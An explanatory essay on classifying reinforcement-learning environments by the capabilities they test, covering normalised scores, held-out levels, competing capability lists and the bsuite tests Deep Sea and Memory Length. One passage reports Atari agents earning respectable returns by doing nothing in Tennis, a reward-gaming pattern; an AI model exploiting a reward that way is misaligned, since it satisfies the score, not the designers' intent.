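# Organising reinforcement-learning environments by the cognitive capabilities they test

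## Reinforcement learning, its environments and their scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent's environment is the simulated or real world in which it acts. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of environments with agreed rules for scoring. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, analysed more than 2,000 publications on such environments and remarked that researchers often choose an environment because it is popular rather than because it suits their question.

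Another way to organise environments is by the capabilities they test. A capability is an ability, such as exploration, memory, generalisation or object manipulation, that an evaluator infers from an agent's behaviour across many tasks. The score on any single task is only evidence of the capability.

### Observation, action and reward

A simple example of an environment is a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, with an exit on square 5. The agent starts on square 3. At each step, it observes the number of its square and chooses an action, left or right. The environment then moves the agent and gives it a reward of −0.1, with 1 added if the move reaches the exit. One run from start to finish is called an episode. In this example, an episode ends when the agent reaches the exit or has made ten moves.

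The return is the total reward an agent collects in one episode. An agent that walks straight to the exit needs two moves and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the best possible return. An agent that first steps left needs four moves and earns 0.6. Regret is the best possible return minus the agent's return, so the second agent has a regret of 0.2. A third agent that pushes against the left-hand wall until time runs out earns −1.0 and has a regret of 1.8.

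An agent's policy is the rule it uses to act, which gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go right" is the best policy in this corridor. Tossing a coin to choose left or right is also a policy, and many benchmarks define a score of zero as the performance of a random agent like this.

Because the agent sees the number of its square, it knows the full state of the corridor. This is called full observability, and it also holds in chess and Go. If the agent senses only whether there is a wall beside it, squares 2, 3 and 4 look alike and the corridor is only partially observable. The agent still does not need memory, since always going right works. But if the exit is placed at either end at random, and a lamp shows the correct end on the first step only, the agent has to remember what it saw. The task then places a demand on memory, where demand means how much of a given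 capability a task requires.

Atari games have the same feature in a milder form. A single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so most agents receive the last four frames together. Castro (2025) found in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that changing the number of frames greatly affects scores, and concluded that the games are partially observable, though researchers often treat them as fully observable.

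### Environment and task

Much of the literature uses "environment" to mean the whole problem, including the goal, but Luo and colleagues separate the environment from the task. They define an environment as a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A task adds a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a horizon that determines when an episode ends, and a discount factor.

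The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the agent maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that Atari agents generally do better when they learn from the discounted sum, although researchers judge them on the undiscounted total.

One environment can support many tasks. In the same maze, an agent might have to find the exit, patrol the corridors or avoid traps. A task can also stay the same while the environment changes, as when an agent has to grasp a cup on tables with different friction. Evaluators need to distinguish the two kinds of change because a new reward in a familiar maze tests whether the agent can apply what it knows to a new goal, while new friction tests whether its control still works under different physics.

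Designers also need to check that rewards reflect what they intended. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) found that doing nothing was the best of their simple policies in *Tennis*, *Double Dunk* and *Journey Escape*, because an agent that does not play loses no points. An agent may therefore get a respectable return in *Tennis* without ever hitting a ball.

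### From Cart-Pole to games for language models

The early benchmarks were small. In Cart-Pole, from 1983, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Mountain Car, from 1990, the agent rocks an underpowered car back and forth until the car can climb out of a valley. A few numbers describe the full state of each environment.

The Arcade Learning Environment let researchers test agents on a larger scale. Bellemare and colleagues built it on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent sees the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. The games appealed to researchers because they were varied, hard enough to interest people, and made by outsiders with no stake in any learning algorithm. The standard suite now has about 60 games.

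In 2015 the agent DQN learned many of these games from the screen alone and matched or beat a human tester at a large share of them. It trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play at the console's 60 frames per second. A later variant, Atari 100k, limits agents to just under two hours of play per game, and by 2023 agents had passed the human reference score on that variant too. Castro reports that many researchers now regard the suite as saturated, meaning that further gains are hard to achieve and not very informative.

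In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) make a different complaint, that the score in a complex game does not isolate any one capability because doing well takes many at once. Their suite, bsuite, consists of small environments that each target one or a few capabilities.

Language models have since begun to play games. They need a harness, the software that feeds the model its observations, keeps its history and passes on its actions. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept images on 20 Atari games, in 30-second runs with the game paused while the model reasoned. Specialised reinforcement-learning agents were available for 16 of the games and ranked first on 14 of them. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have since had stronger successors.

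Progress has been quicker on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Scores depend on the harness as well as the model, and the harness accounts for part of that rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the same reasoning setting, the model scored 54.8% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests.

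### The normalised score and what an average hides

Raw returns from different games are not comparable, because each game counts points on its own scale. The usual remedy is the normalised score:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

A random agent gets a normalised score of 0, and the reference, often a human player, gets 1. A negative score means worse than random. Both anchors are necessary. When Bellemare and colleagues divided by the random agent's score alone, ordinary results in *Freeway* came out in the thousands because a random agent's raw score in that game is close to 0.

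*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists standard reference values for Atari. In *Breakout* the random agent scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, so an agent with 16.1 points has a normalised score of (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 0.5, and an agent with 400 points has 13.8. In *Pong* the references are −20.7 and 14.6, so a perfect 21 points gives a normalised score of only 1.2. An agent with 400 points in *Breakout* and 21 in *Pong* therefore has a mean normalised score of 7.5, nearly all of it from *Breakout*.

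The choice of human matters even more. The human in the 2012 paper was a beginner who scored 156 in *Seaquest*, while the later standard reference is a professional games tester who scored 42,054.7. One of the 2012 learning agents scored 665. Its normalised score is 11.6 against the beginner, using the 2012 paper's random score of 108, but 0.014 against the professional. Test conditions differed somewhat between the two studies, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. A claim that an agent is "above human level" therefore means little without a description of the human it was compared with.

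Castro describes how researchers came to their current practice of normalising scores against the human tester, combining all games and repeated training runs into one figure, and ranking algorithms by it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed that a few outlying games can dominate the mean, while the median does not change even if an agent scores zero on nearly half the games. They recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all scores, and many Atari papers now use it. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it because easy games such as *Breakout*, *Boxing* and *Krull* would otherwise inflate the result.

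These methods address a statistical problem well, but they do not show which abilities an agent has. The interquartile mean even discards the lowest quarter of scores, where a missing capability would show. Agarwal and colleagues also propose plotting the share of runs that exceed each score level. This plot shows that an agent fails some games, but not what those games have in common.

Suppose one agent has normalised scores of 0.9 for exploration, 0.9 for memory and 0.0 for generalisation, and another has 0.6 for each. Both have a mean of 0.6, but the first has a higher median, at 0.9 against 0.6. The second agent is the better choice for unfamiliar layouts because it scores higher on generalisation, which neither the mean nor the median shows.

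Real results follow this pattern. Fu and colleagues gave several models 60 closed-choice questions about game frames, 20 each on perception, motion and the next action to take. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, scored 88% on perception, 51% on motion and 48% on the next action. Claude Opus 4.6, at low reasoning effort, scored 61%, 65% and 65%. Their overall scores were nearly equal, at 62.3% and 63.7%. With 20 questions per category, differences of a few points mean little, but the 27-point difference in perception is hard to attribute to chance.

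An average score also depends on which environments the suite contains. Eleven of the 20 games in *AtariBench* are shooters and only two have route planning as their main skill, so a mean over its games mostly measures aiming and dodging. The ranking of algorithms can therefore change when researchers average over a different subset of Atari games.

### Held-out levels and held-out task sets

Evaluators try to guard against memorised solutions by testing on unseen material. The phrase covers two procedures that answer different questions.

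Held-out levels are layouts that the agent has not seen, in an environment where it has already trained. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a protocol in which an agent trains for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels, then plays levels from the full range the level generator can produce, without further learning. The generalisation gap is the difference between the agent's training and test performance. A large gap suggests that the agent has memorised the 200 training levels. The protocol tests a single trained agent, and the rules, controls and goal are the same as in training.

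A held-out task set consists of tasks that the researchers have not looked at while developing their method. A new agent may train from scratch on each task, but everything the researchers decided beforehand must stay fixed. This includes the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that a person chooses and the agent does not learn. A held-out task set therefore tests both the method and the judgement of the people who tuned it.

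Bellemare and colleagues built this second safeguard into the Arcade Learning Environment from the start. They tuned their methods on five games, the development set, and then ran them on 50 others drawn at random from 123 candidates. They wrote that researchers should ideally run the test games only once and change nothing afterwards. One of their methods, DISCO, which detects objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the development games but much worse on the rest, and a comparison on the development games alone would have missed most of this drop. In *Zaxxon*, for example, DISCO scored 70 points, while a much simpler method scored 1,392.

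Tuning hyperparameters on a separate set of games became less common. By 2017, Machado and colleagues had found papers that selected hyperparameters on the entire suite, and some that tuned them separately for each game. Castro wrote in 2025 that using separate tuning games had become even less common.

Passing one of the two tests does not mean passing the other. If a team tunes its learning rate until results on the held-out levels look good, those levels no longer count as unseen for the method, even though no agent trained on them. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, add that success on held-out levels does not show that a policy will transfer to another game, where the actions and objectives may mean something different.

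With language models, developers often tune the harness and the prompt. One example in the survey by Luo, Li and colleagues is Kepler, a harness that reached 100% on all 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, after Kepler's developer had worked on those games. The same model scored 30.16% with the standard harness on games that ARC Prize does not publish. Some of that difference must come from a better harness and some from familiarity with the games, and only a run of Kepler on unseen games could separate the two.

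### The steps of an evaluation by capability

An evaluation organised by capability starts with a list of capabilities and the behaviour that would count as evidence for each. The evaluator then needs tasks that require those capabilities. Some will be diagnostic environments, which are small and designed so that success depends mainly on one capability. Others will be existing environments, which the evaluator has to label with the capabilities they require.

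The evaluator records the results in a capability profile, with a separate score for each capability. A low score calls for further tests, because an agent can fail a memory task through poor visual perception or because its harness drops its history. Finally, the evaluator checks whether the conclusions hold on a held-out set of tasks that was not used to choose the labels, the harness or the hyperparameters.

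## Choosing the list of capabilities

Researchers have published several lists of capabilities for evaluating agents, and the lists overlap little. No capability has its own entry on all five lists compared here. Three have an entry for memory, two for exploration and only one for object manipulation.

### Five lists compared

bsuite, the collection of small environments by Osband and colleagues, reports seven capabilities. Basic learning is the ability to find a good policy in very simple problems. Noise and scale repeat those problems with random variation in the rewards, or with the rewards multiplied by anything from 0.01 to 100. Credit assignment means working out which earlier action led to a later reward. The other entries are exploration, memory and generalisation.

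*SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities for language-model agents and uses six games, from Rock Paper Scissors to Minecraft, that require them to different degrees. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on its games without instructions, describes four components of what it calls agentic intelligence. Luo and colleagues classify existing environments by eight capabilities.

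The longest list is in Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes assessing artificial general intelligence against ten human cognitive faculties. The framework includes no environments, but it is relevant to interactive tasks because its appendix covers learning from reward, motor control, computer control, tool use and planning.

| List | Capabilities | Where the categories come from | What has no entry of its own |
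|---|---|---|---|
| bsuite (Osband and colleagues) | Basic learning, noise, scale, exploration, credit assignment, memory, generalisation | Parts of the reinforcement-learning problem | Planning, language, object manipulation, hierarchical learning (combining short skills into longer behaviour) |
| SmartPlay (Wu and colleagues) | Long-text understanding, reasoning, instruction following, planning, generalisation, understanding the odds, learning from interactions, error handling, spatial reasoning | Game design | Exploration, memory, vision, motor control |
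| Luo and colleagues | Control and manipulation, strategy and game play, planning and search, deduction and inference, numerical computation, structural analysis and evaluation, induction and generalisation, memory and retrieval | Cognitive psychology and neurobiology | Exploration, credit assignment, perception |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | Exploration, modelling, goal-setting, planning and execution | An analysis of what an agent has to do in an unfamiliar environment | Memory, language, real-time motor control |
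| DeepMind's framework (Burnell and colleagues) | Perception, generation (producing outputs, including actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning and inhibition), problem solving, social cognition | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | Exploration, generalisation |

Some benchmarks leave out capabilities deliberately. ARC-AGI-3 excludes language and cultural symbols so that acquired knowledge does not help, and its games are turn-based so that quick reflexes do not matter. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that bsuite has no experiments on hierarchical learning, and they do not claim that it covers even most of the important issues.

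Other gaps are easier to overlook, such as the lack of a category for exploration. One of SmartPlay's games has two slot machines with unknown odds, and the player has to try both before settling on the better one. This is a textbook exploration problem, but SmartPlay counts it under learning from interactions and understanding the odds. The list by Luo and colleagues has no category that covers exploration. An evaluator who uses that list may blame weak planning or memory when an agent never finds the key in a maze because it explores poorly.

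### The eight capabilities of Luo and colleagues

Luo and colleagues link each of their capabilities to a concept from cognitive psychology:

| Capability | What it means | Psychological concept | Example environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and manipulation | Precise, rapid control of a real or simulated body | Sensorimotor coordination, proprioception (sensing one's own body) | MuJoCo (simulated physics), Meta-World (robot-arm tasks) |
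| Strategy and game play | Acting well against or alongside others, often with incomplete information | Theory of mind, social cognition | Atari, StarCraft II |
| Planning and search | Simulating future outcomes before acting | Prospective memory, mental simulation | Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), WebArena (web browsing) |
| Deduction and inference | Multi-step logical reasoning about hidden properties or causes | Relational reasoning | Lean 4 (computer-checked proofs), ProcessBench (checking steps of reasoning) |
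| Numerical computation | Arithmetic and exact handling of quantities | Numerical cognition, symbolic processing | GSM8K (school mathematics), Countdown (reaching a target number) |
| Structural analysis and evaluation | Parsing and changing structures such as graphs, code or web pages | Syntactic and hierarchical processing | SWE-bench (software repair), OSWorld (desktop computer use) |
| Induction and generalisation | Inferring general rules from a few examples, or transferring skills to unseen environments | Inductive logic, abstract categorisation | Procgen (2D games with generated levels), NetHack (a dungeon game) |
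| Memory and retrieval | Storing and recalling information that the current observation lacks | Working memory, episodic buffer | Memory Maze (3D navigation), WebShop (online shopping) |

The definitions are more useful than some of the decisions about which environments to place in each category. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and intend, yet the strategy category includes Atari games with no opponent, such as *Breakout*. ARC-AGI, the series of puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3, is listed under deduction, even though Luo and colleagues describe it as a test of inductive abstraction.

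Using terms from psychology does not always settle how to classify a capability. Luo and colleagues connect prospective memory with planning, while Burnell and colleagues list it under memory in DeepMind's framework, defining it as remembering to carry out a planned action when a cue arises.

### Where the categories come from

Most lists draw on the parts of the learning problem, the psychology of humans and animals, or statistical patterns in scores.

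bsuite is the clearest example of a list that starts from the learning problem. According to Osband and colleagues, an efficient agent has to choose which experience to collect, learn efficiently from that experience, and consider effects beyond the next step. Any agent that learns by trial and error faces these challenges, whatever its internal design. Researchers can also define them mathematically, and a failure suggests what to change: an agent that explores badly needs a better exploration method. The drawback is that such lists suit agents that train on the task. The size of the rewards matters to a neural network that learns from them, but much less to a language model whose weights stay fixed while it plays.

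Psychology offers a wider range of abilities and tests that people have already taken. Ansarinia, Clocher and colleagues (2022), in *CogEnv*, turned four human cognitive tests into tasks for reinforcement-learning agents. In one, a matrix test, the player sees a grid with one symbol missing and picks it from eight options. The team gave 20 of these items to 200 people and planned to give the same items to agents trained on 1,000 others. Researchers could then compare which items people and agents find hard, as well as their average scores. An agent that does well overall but struggles with different items than people do probably solves the test differently. *CogEnv* presents such outcomes as hypothetical and reports no agent results. The Animal-AI environment uses tests from animal cognition in a similar way.

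Psychology has no single agreed list, however. DeepMind's framework has ten faculties, and reasoning is one of the basic building blocks. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy for language models, has 14 domains in three layers. It places reasoning in the middle layer, which draws on perception, attention and memory.

In the statistical approach, researchers test many agents on many tasks and look for groups of tasks on which the same agents do well. Factor analysis represents each group by a hidden variable, called a factor, and gives every task a loading, which shows how closely its scores follow that factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 29 language models and 27 tasks. Three factors explained 82% of the variation in scores, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension,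 language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning.

This approach can correct labels experts assign by hand. Two tasks labelled as deductive reasoning had loadings of only 0.40 and 0.28 on the reasoning factor. TruthfulQA, labelled as domain knowledge, had a loading of about 1. But 29 models are few for such an analysis, and the three factors fitted the data poorly. One standard fit index was 0.70, below the 0.90 minimum that is a common rule of thumb. The models also date from 2020 to early 2023, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

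Statistical analysis is better for checking a list of capabilities than for creating one, because it can only find factors that the chosen tasks measure. All 27 tasks in the analysis were text-only, with no environment to act in, so it could not have found a factor for exploration or manipulation.

### Exploration, manipulation and generalisation are different kinds of thing

Suppose a robot arm has to open a box with an unfamiliar latch. Manipulation is the domain of action, which here is moving objects rather than browsing the web or playing chess. Exploration is part of how the agent learns, here by trying the latch in different ways. Generalisation is a relation between this box and the boxes the agent trained on. All three names apply to the same attempt, so a failure could lower all three scores without showing what went wrong.

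Other entries also differ in kind. Memory and planning are abilities that an agent uses while it acts, whereas noise and scale in bsuite are conditions under which it learns.

Whether an environment tests generalisation depends on what the agent trained on. If an agent trains on 200 levels of a Procgen game and then plays new ones, the game tests generalisation. If the agent trains on an unlimited supply of levels from the same generator, every training level is already new to it, so the training and test scores measure nearly the same thing. A label such as "generalisation environment" is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator also states the training levels.

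### What "generalisation" means on different lists

Osband and colleagues define generalisation as learning efficiently from the data an agent collects. In the pole-balancing task Cart-Pole, the exact position and speed of the cart and pole almost never repeat, so memorising is not enough and the agent has to apply what it learned in one state to similar states. bsuite measures the agent's average regret while it learns and has no separate test on new material.

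In one of bsuite's own comparisons, a low generalisation score indicated that the network had trained poorly and did not measure performance on unseen levels. Osband and colleagues trained the same agent, DQN, with three optimisers, which are algorithms for adjusting a neural network's weights. The simplest optimiser did worst in every category, and particularly badly on environments that involved generalisation or scale.

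In much of the other literature, including work on Procgen, generalisation means performance on held-out levels. Luo and colleagues use the term for both this and the ability to infer a rule from a few examples. In SmartPlay, Wu and colleagues define generalisation as excelling at a wide range of tasks. They grade each game by how much it varies, from a fixed environment to a world generated afresh each time.

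An agent that memorises 200 training levels can master them quickly but fail on level 201. Another agent may need ten times as much practice but then play new levels as well as old ones. A single "generalisation" score cannot distinguish efficient learning from good performance on new levels. Naming the measurement, such as "regret during training" or "return on held-out levels", is clearer.

### Do human categories fit machines?

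Many of the names on these lists were first used to describe people, and they may not match the way machines' abilities divide. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the problem to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the arm has no pulse.

The argument rests on how psychologists construct a test. They define a trait, write questions that should reflect it, try the questions on a sample of people and keep those that fit. The resulting score has a known meaning for the population the sample came from. A language model does not belong to that population, so the questions may not reflect the trait in the same way. The trait may also take a different form in the model, or not exist in it at all.

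Sühr and colleagues express the first part of this problem with a standard model of test scores:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on question i, ξ is the hidden trait, λᵢ is the loading of the question on the trait, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. A test has measurement invariance if its scores depend on the trait alone and not on the group g to which the test-taker belongs:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

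F is the distribution of scores, so the equation means that test-takers with the same level y of the trait have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In a test of recalling ten digits in order, a person has to hold the digits in mind, while a language model may still have them in its input and can copy them. Even if the two had equally good memories in some general sense, the test would be much easier for the model, so the same score would mean different things for each.

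The objection is strongest against measures that rank machines on a human scale. In DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues propose to report the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each faculty, using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Luo and colleagues borrow psychological concepts but no human norms, so the only question for their list is whether those concepts apply to machines. The objection hardly affects bsuite, because it compares agents with a random policy or the best achievable return.

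Burnell and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They describe what a system can accomplish but leave open how it does so, and present their list of faculties as a starting point. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world by lidar (laser ranging). Their list also includes direct perception of text, which people can perceive only through sight, touch or hearing.

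Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, defend using human abilities as a starting point for the search, but not as a standard that every mind must meet. They warn against two errors. The first is concluding that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something incidental to the ability caused the failure. In one comparison on complex nested sentences, people beat language models, but only the people had received instructions and training. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they matched or beat the people. The second error is dismissing a method because humans do not use it. A model with its own general procedure for addition can add, even if people add differently.

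These replies justify using human categories to search for abilities, but they do not show that a score means the same thing for a person and a machine, which is Sühr and colleagues' concern. The positions are otherwise fairly close, because Sühr and colleagues accept that some traits of language models may overlap with human ones, and Millière and Rathkopf treat each ability as an empirical question. An evaluator can reasonably call a group of tasks "memory". Before treating the group's score as a measure of one ability, the evaluator should check that agents that do well on some of the tasks also tend to do well on the others.

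### Criteria for a usable list

A usable list names each ability only once and does not mix abilities with domains. It separates two abilities only if real agents can be good at one and poor at the other. It also includes only abilities that an evaluator can record from the agent's behaviour, without looking inside the agent. bsuite follows this last rule strictly, so it can compare agents with quite different internal designs.

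Goal-setting, one of the four components in *ARC-AGI-3*, is harder to observe. A player that does not finish a level may have chosen the wrong goal, or chosen the right one and failed to reach it. The benchmark combines all four components into one measure, which compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need, so its official score does not provide a capability profile.

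Two capabilities come apart if some agents are good at one and poor at the other. SmartPlay shows how a benchmark's design can prevent this. Wu and colleagues rated the demand that each game places on each capability, with 1 as the lowest rating and 3 or 4 as the highest:

| Capability | Two-armed bandits | Rock Paper Scissors | Tower of Hanoi | Messenger | Crafter | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
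| Long-text understanding | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Instruction following | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Generalisation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding the odds | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning from interactions | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error handling | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

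Two-armed bandits is a slot-machine game. In Messenger, the player reads a manual to find out which objects are dangerous and then delivers a message. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game. The ratings follow explicit rules. For example, a game gets a 2 for planning if it takes five or more planning steps, and a 3 if the player must also pursue several objectives at once.

Wu and colleagues calculate a model's score for capability c as a weighted average of its game scores:

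p(c) = Σ d(c, g) · s(g) / Σ d(c, g)

The sums run over the games g. The rating d(c, g) comes from the table, and s(g) is the model's score on game g, scaled so that the lowest possible result is 0 and the human baseline is 1.

The rows for reasoning and planning are identical, so on these six games the formula gives every model the same score for both, even if its two abilities differ. More generally, nine averages of six game scores cannot all vary independently. Crafter has the highest or joint highest rating in seven of the nine rows, so a poor result there lowers most of a model's nine capability scores.

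The lowest rating also distorts the averages. For spatial reasoning, a 1 means that the game requires none, but the game still counts towards the average. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 0.70 for spatial reasoning on the six games, but 0.60 without the three that require none. Rating such games 0 would remove this distortion. Adding games with different combinations of demands would help to separate the capabilities.

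bsuite provides evidence that some capabilities do come apart. Osband and colleagues compared DQN with two other agents: Bootstrapped DQN, a variant that estimates its own uncertainty and uses it to guide exploration, and an agent with a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next. DQN did well on basic tasks but very poorly on exploration and memory. Bootstrapped DQN had nearly the same profile except for a much higher exploration score. The recurrent agent was the only one to beat random play on memory, and typically did worse than the other two on everything else. Exploration and memory therefore vary separately, and each difference matches a known difference in design.

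### Applying the criteria

Exploration meets all three criteria, at least for agents that learn from scratch. It is distinct from learning efficiently, because an agent can collect useful experience and still learn little from it. It is observable, because an evaluator can record which states an agent visits and which actions it tries. The difference between DQN and Bootstrapped DQN shows that exploration can vary independently of the other capabilities.

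In DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. A language model that explores well only when the prompt tells it to has the ability but not the tendency. Running the same task with and without that instruction would show the difference.

Generalisation does not meet the criteria for a separate entry in the list. In bsuite's summaries, four experiments are labelled "generalisation", but all four also count towards basic learning or exploration, so no experiment isolates it. When generalisation means performance on held-out levels, an evaluator can observe it only by comparing two scores, and can make that comparison for any capability. An agent's navigation score, for example, can differ between familiar and new mazes, and so can its memory score.

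Both values are necessary. An agent with normalised scores of 0.9 on familiar levels and 0.8 on new ones has a gap of 0.1. An agent that scores 0.2 on both has no gap but is clearly weaker.

Evaluators often do not know which kinds of task a language model has already seen in training. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think on the ARC Prize Foundation's earlier puzzles, which represent colours by numbers. The model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the benchmark's name. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on similar puzzles.

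Manipulation is a domain that draws on several capabilities. DeepMind's framework assigns recognising the object to perception, moving the arm to generation, and choosing the order of movements to executive functions. An evaluator can easily check whether the object ended up in the right place, but an agent can fail through any one of these capabilities, so a single manipulation score does not show which one is missing.

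The evaluator can instead treat manipulation as a setting and test separate capabilities within it. One task might place an object in plain view within easy reach of a robot arm, to check perception and basic control. Another could hide the object in one of three boxes, so the arm has to explore. A third could show the correct box only at the start, so the arm has to remember it. Each task can use both familiar and new objects to measure generalisation. If the arm fails the plain-view task, its failures on the other two reveal little about exploration or memory.

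## Testing exploration and memory

Exploration and memory suit diagnostic environments because a designer can test each with a tiny problem in which seeing, moving and reasoning are trivial. In bsuite, Osband and colleagues use Deep Sea to test exploration and Memory Length to test memory.

### Three parts and five requirements

A bsuite experiment is more than an environment. It has three parts:

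- **Environments:** a fixed set, usually one problem at several sizes.
- **Interaction:** the number of episodes the agent gets.
- **Analysis:** a fixed procedure that turns the agent's behaviour into plots and a score between 0 and 1.

The number of episodes is part of the test because even a random agent would find the reward in a small maze given enough time.

Osband and colleagues also set five requirements for every experiment:

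| Requirement | Meaning | Deep Sea | Memory Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | The result depends on one key issue | Only persistent exploration reaches the reward on large grids | Only an agent that retains its first observation can beat guessing |
| Simple | Nothing else makes the problem hard | The observation is just the agent's position | Only the last action matters |
| Challenging | The problem pushes agents beyond their normal range | Random play has almost no chance on large grids | Up to 99 steps separate the cue from the decision |
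| Scalable | The difficulty rises gradually | Grids grow to 50 by 50 | Episodes grow from 1 to 100 steps |
| Fast | Results arrive within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor | Episodes have at most 50 steps | Episodes have at most 100 steps |

Older diagnostic environments, such as the exploration test RiverSwim, came in one size, so they showed whether an agent passed but not how its performance changed as the problem grew. Researchers can repeat fast tests after every change to an agent. In August 2019, a full bsuite run for DQN cost less than $6 in rented computing.

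### Deep Sea

Deep Sea is a grid of N by N squares. The agent starts in the top left corner, and each step takes it one row down and either left or right. The episode ends after N steps. A step left gives a reward of 0, and a step right gives a reward of -0.01/N. An agent that goes right every time receives an extra reward of 1.

The best possible return is therefore 1 − N × 0.01/N = 0.99. Always going left returns 0, and any mixture of left and right moves returns slightly less than 0. Until the agent finds the reward, all its experience favours going left. A single step to the left puts the reward out of reach for the rest of the episode.

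The agent has two actions, and which one moves it right varies from square to square in a fixed random pattern, so the agent cannot succeed by repeating one action.

A random agent goes right every time with probability 2⁻ᴺ. Over bsuite's 10,000 episodes, its prospects are as follows:

| N | Chance per episode | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 9.8 | more than 99.9% |
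| 14 | 1 in 16,384 | 0.6 | 46% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | practically 0 | practically 0 |

To pass, the agent must bring its average regret below 0.9. An episode without the reward has a regret of at least 0.99, so the agent must collect the reward in roughly a tenth of its episodes. A random agent at N = 10 collects it in only a thousandth. An agent can pass on small grids by learning from early lucky successes, but has to search deliberately on large ones.

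Such a search is feasible even at N = 50. The agent can reach only 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275 squares, with two actions in each. If it tried at least one new combination of square and action in every episode, it would find the reward within 2,550 episodes. Osband and colleagues call this kind of planning ahead to learn "deep exploration".

DQN instead takes a random action on 5% of steps and otherwise the action it currently rates best. Once it rates left as best everywhere, it goes right on only 2.5% of steps. Its chance of going right ten times in a row is then about 1 in 10¹⁶, far lower than the random agent's.

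Bootstrapped DQN trains several value networks, which estimate the future reward from each action. The networks start out different, so their estimates differ for squares the agent has rarely visited. The agent follows one network throughout each episode. If that network overestimates the reward on the right-hand side, the agent keeps going right for many steps.

Osband and colleagues compared both agents with a recurrent version of A2C, which learns a policy directly. Only Bootstrapped DQN scored well. The number of episodes it needed rose steadily with grid size up to N = 50, which suggests it could handle larger grids too. It failed on large grids with one or three networks but solved them reliably with ten, and using 30 was not much better.

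Because Deep Sea is deterministic, an agent could pass by memorising a single sequence of actions. bsuite therefore includes a version with random movements and noisy rewards. It also includes Cartpole Swingup, in which the agent has to swing a pole upright and rewards are rare. Even with many networks, Bootstrapped DQN did not solve every version. Osband and colleagues suspected that unstable training was the cause, so a low score in Cartpole Swingup is weaker evidence of poor exploration than a low score in Deep Sea.

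### Memory Length

Memory Length measures for how many steps an agent can remember one bit of information. On the first of N steps, the agent sees a cue, either +1 or −1. After that it sees 0 instead, and a clock showing how much of the episode has passed. On the last step it earns 1 if its action matches the cue and −1 if it does not. Earlier actions have no effect, so the agent cannot use them to leave itself a reminder. In a physical maze, by contrast, a robot could keep track of a left turn by staying close to the left-hand wall.

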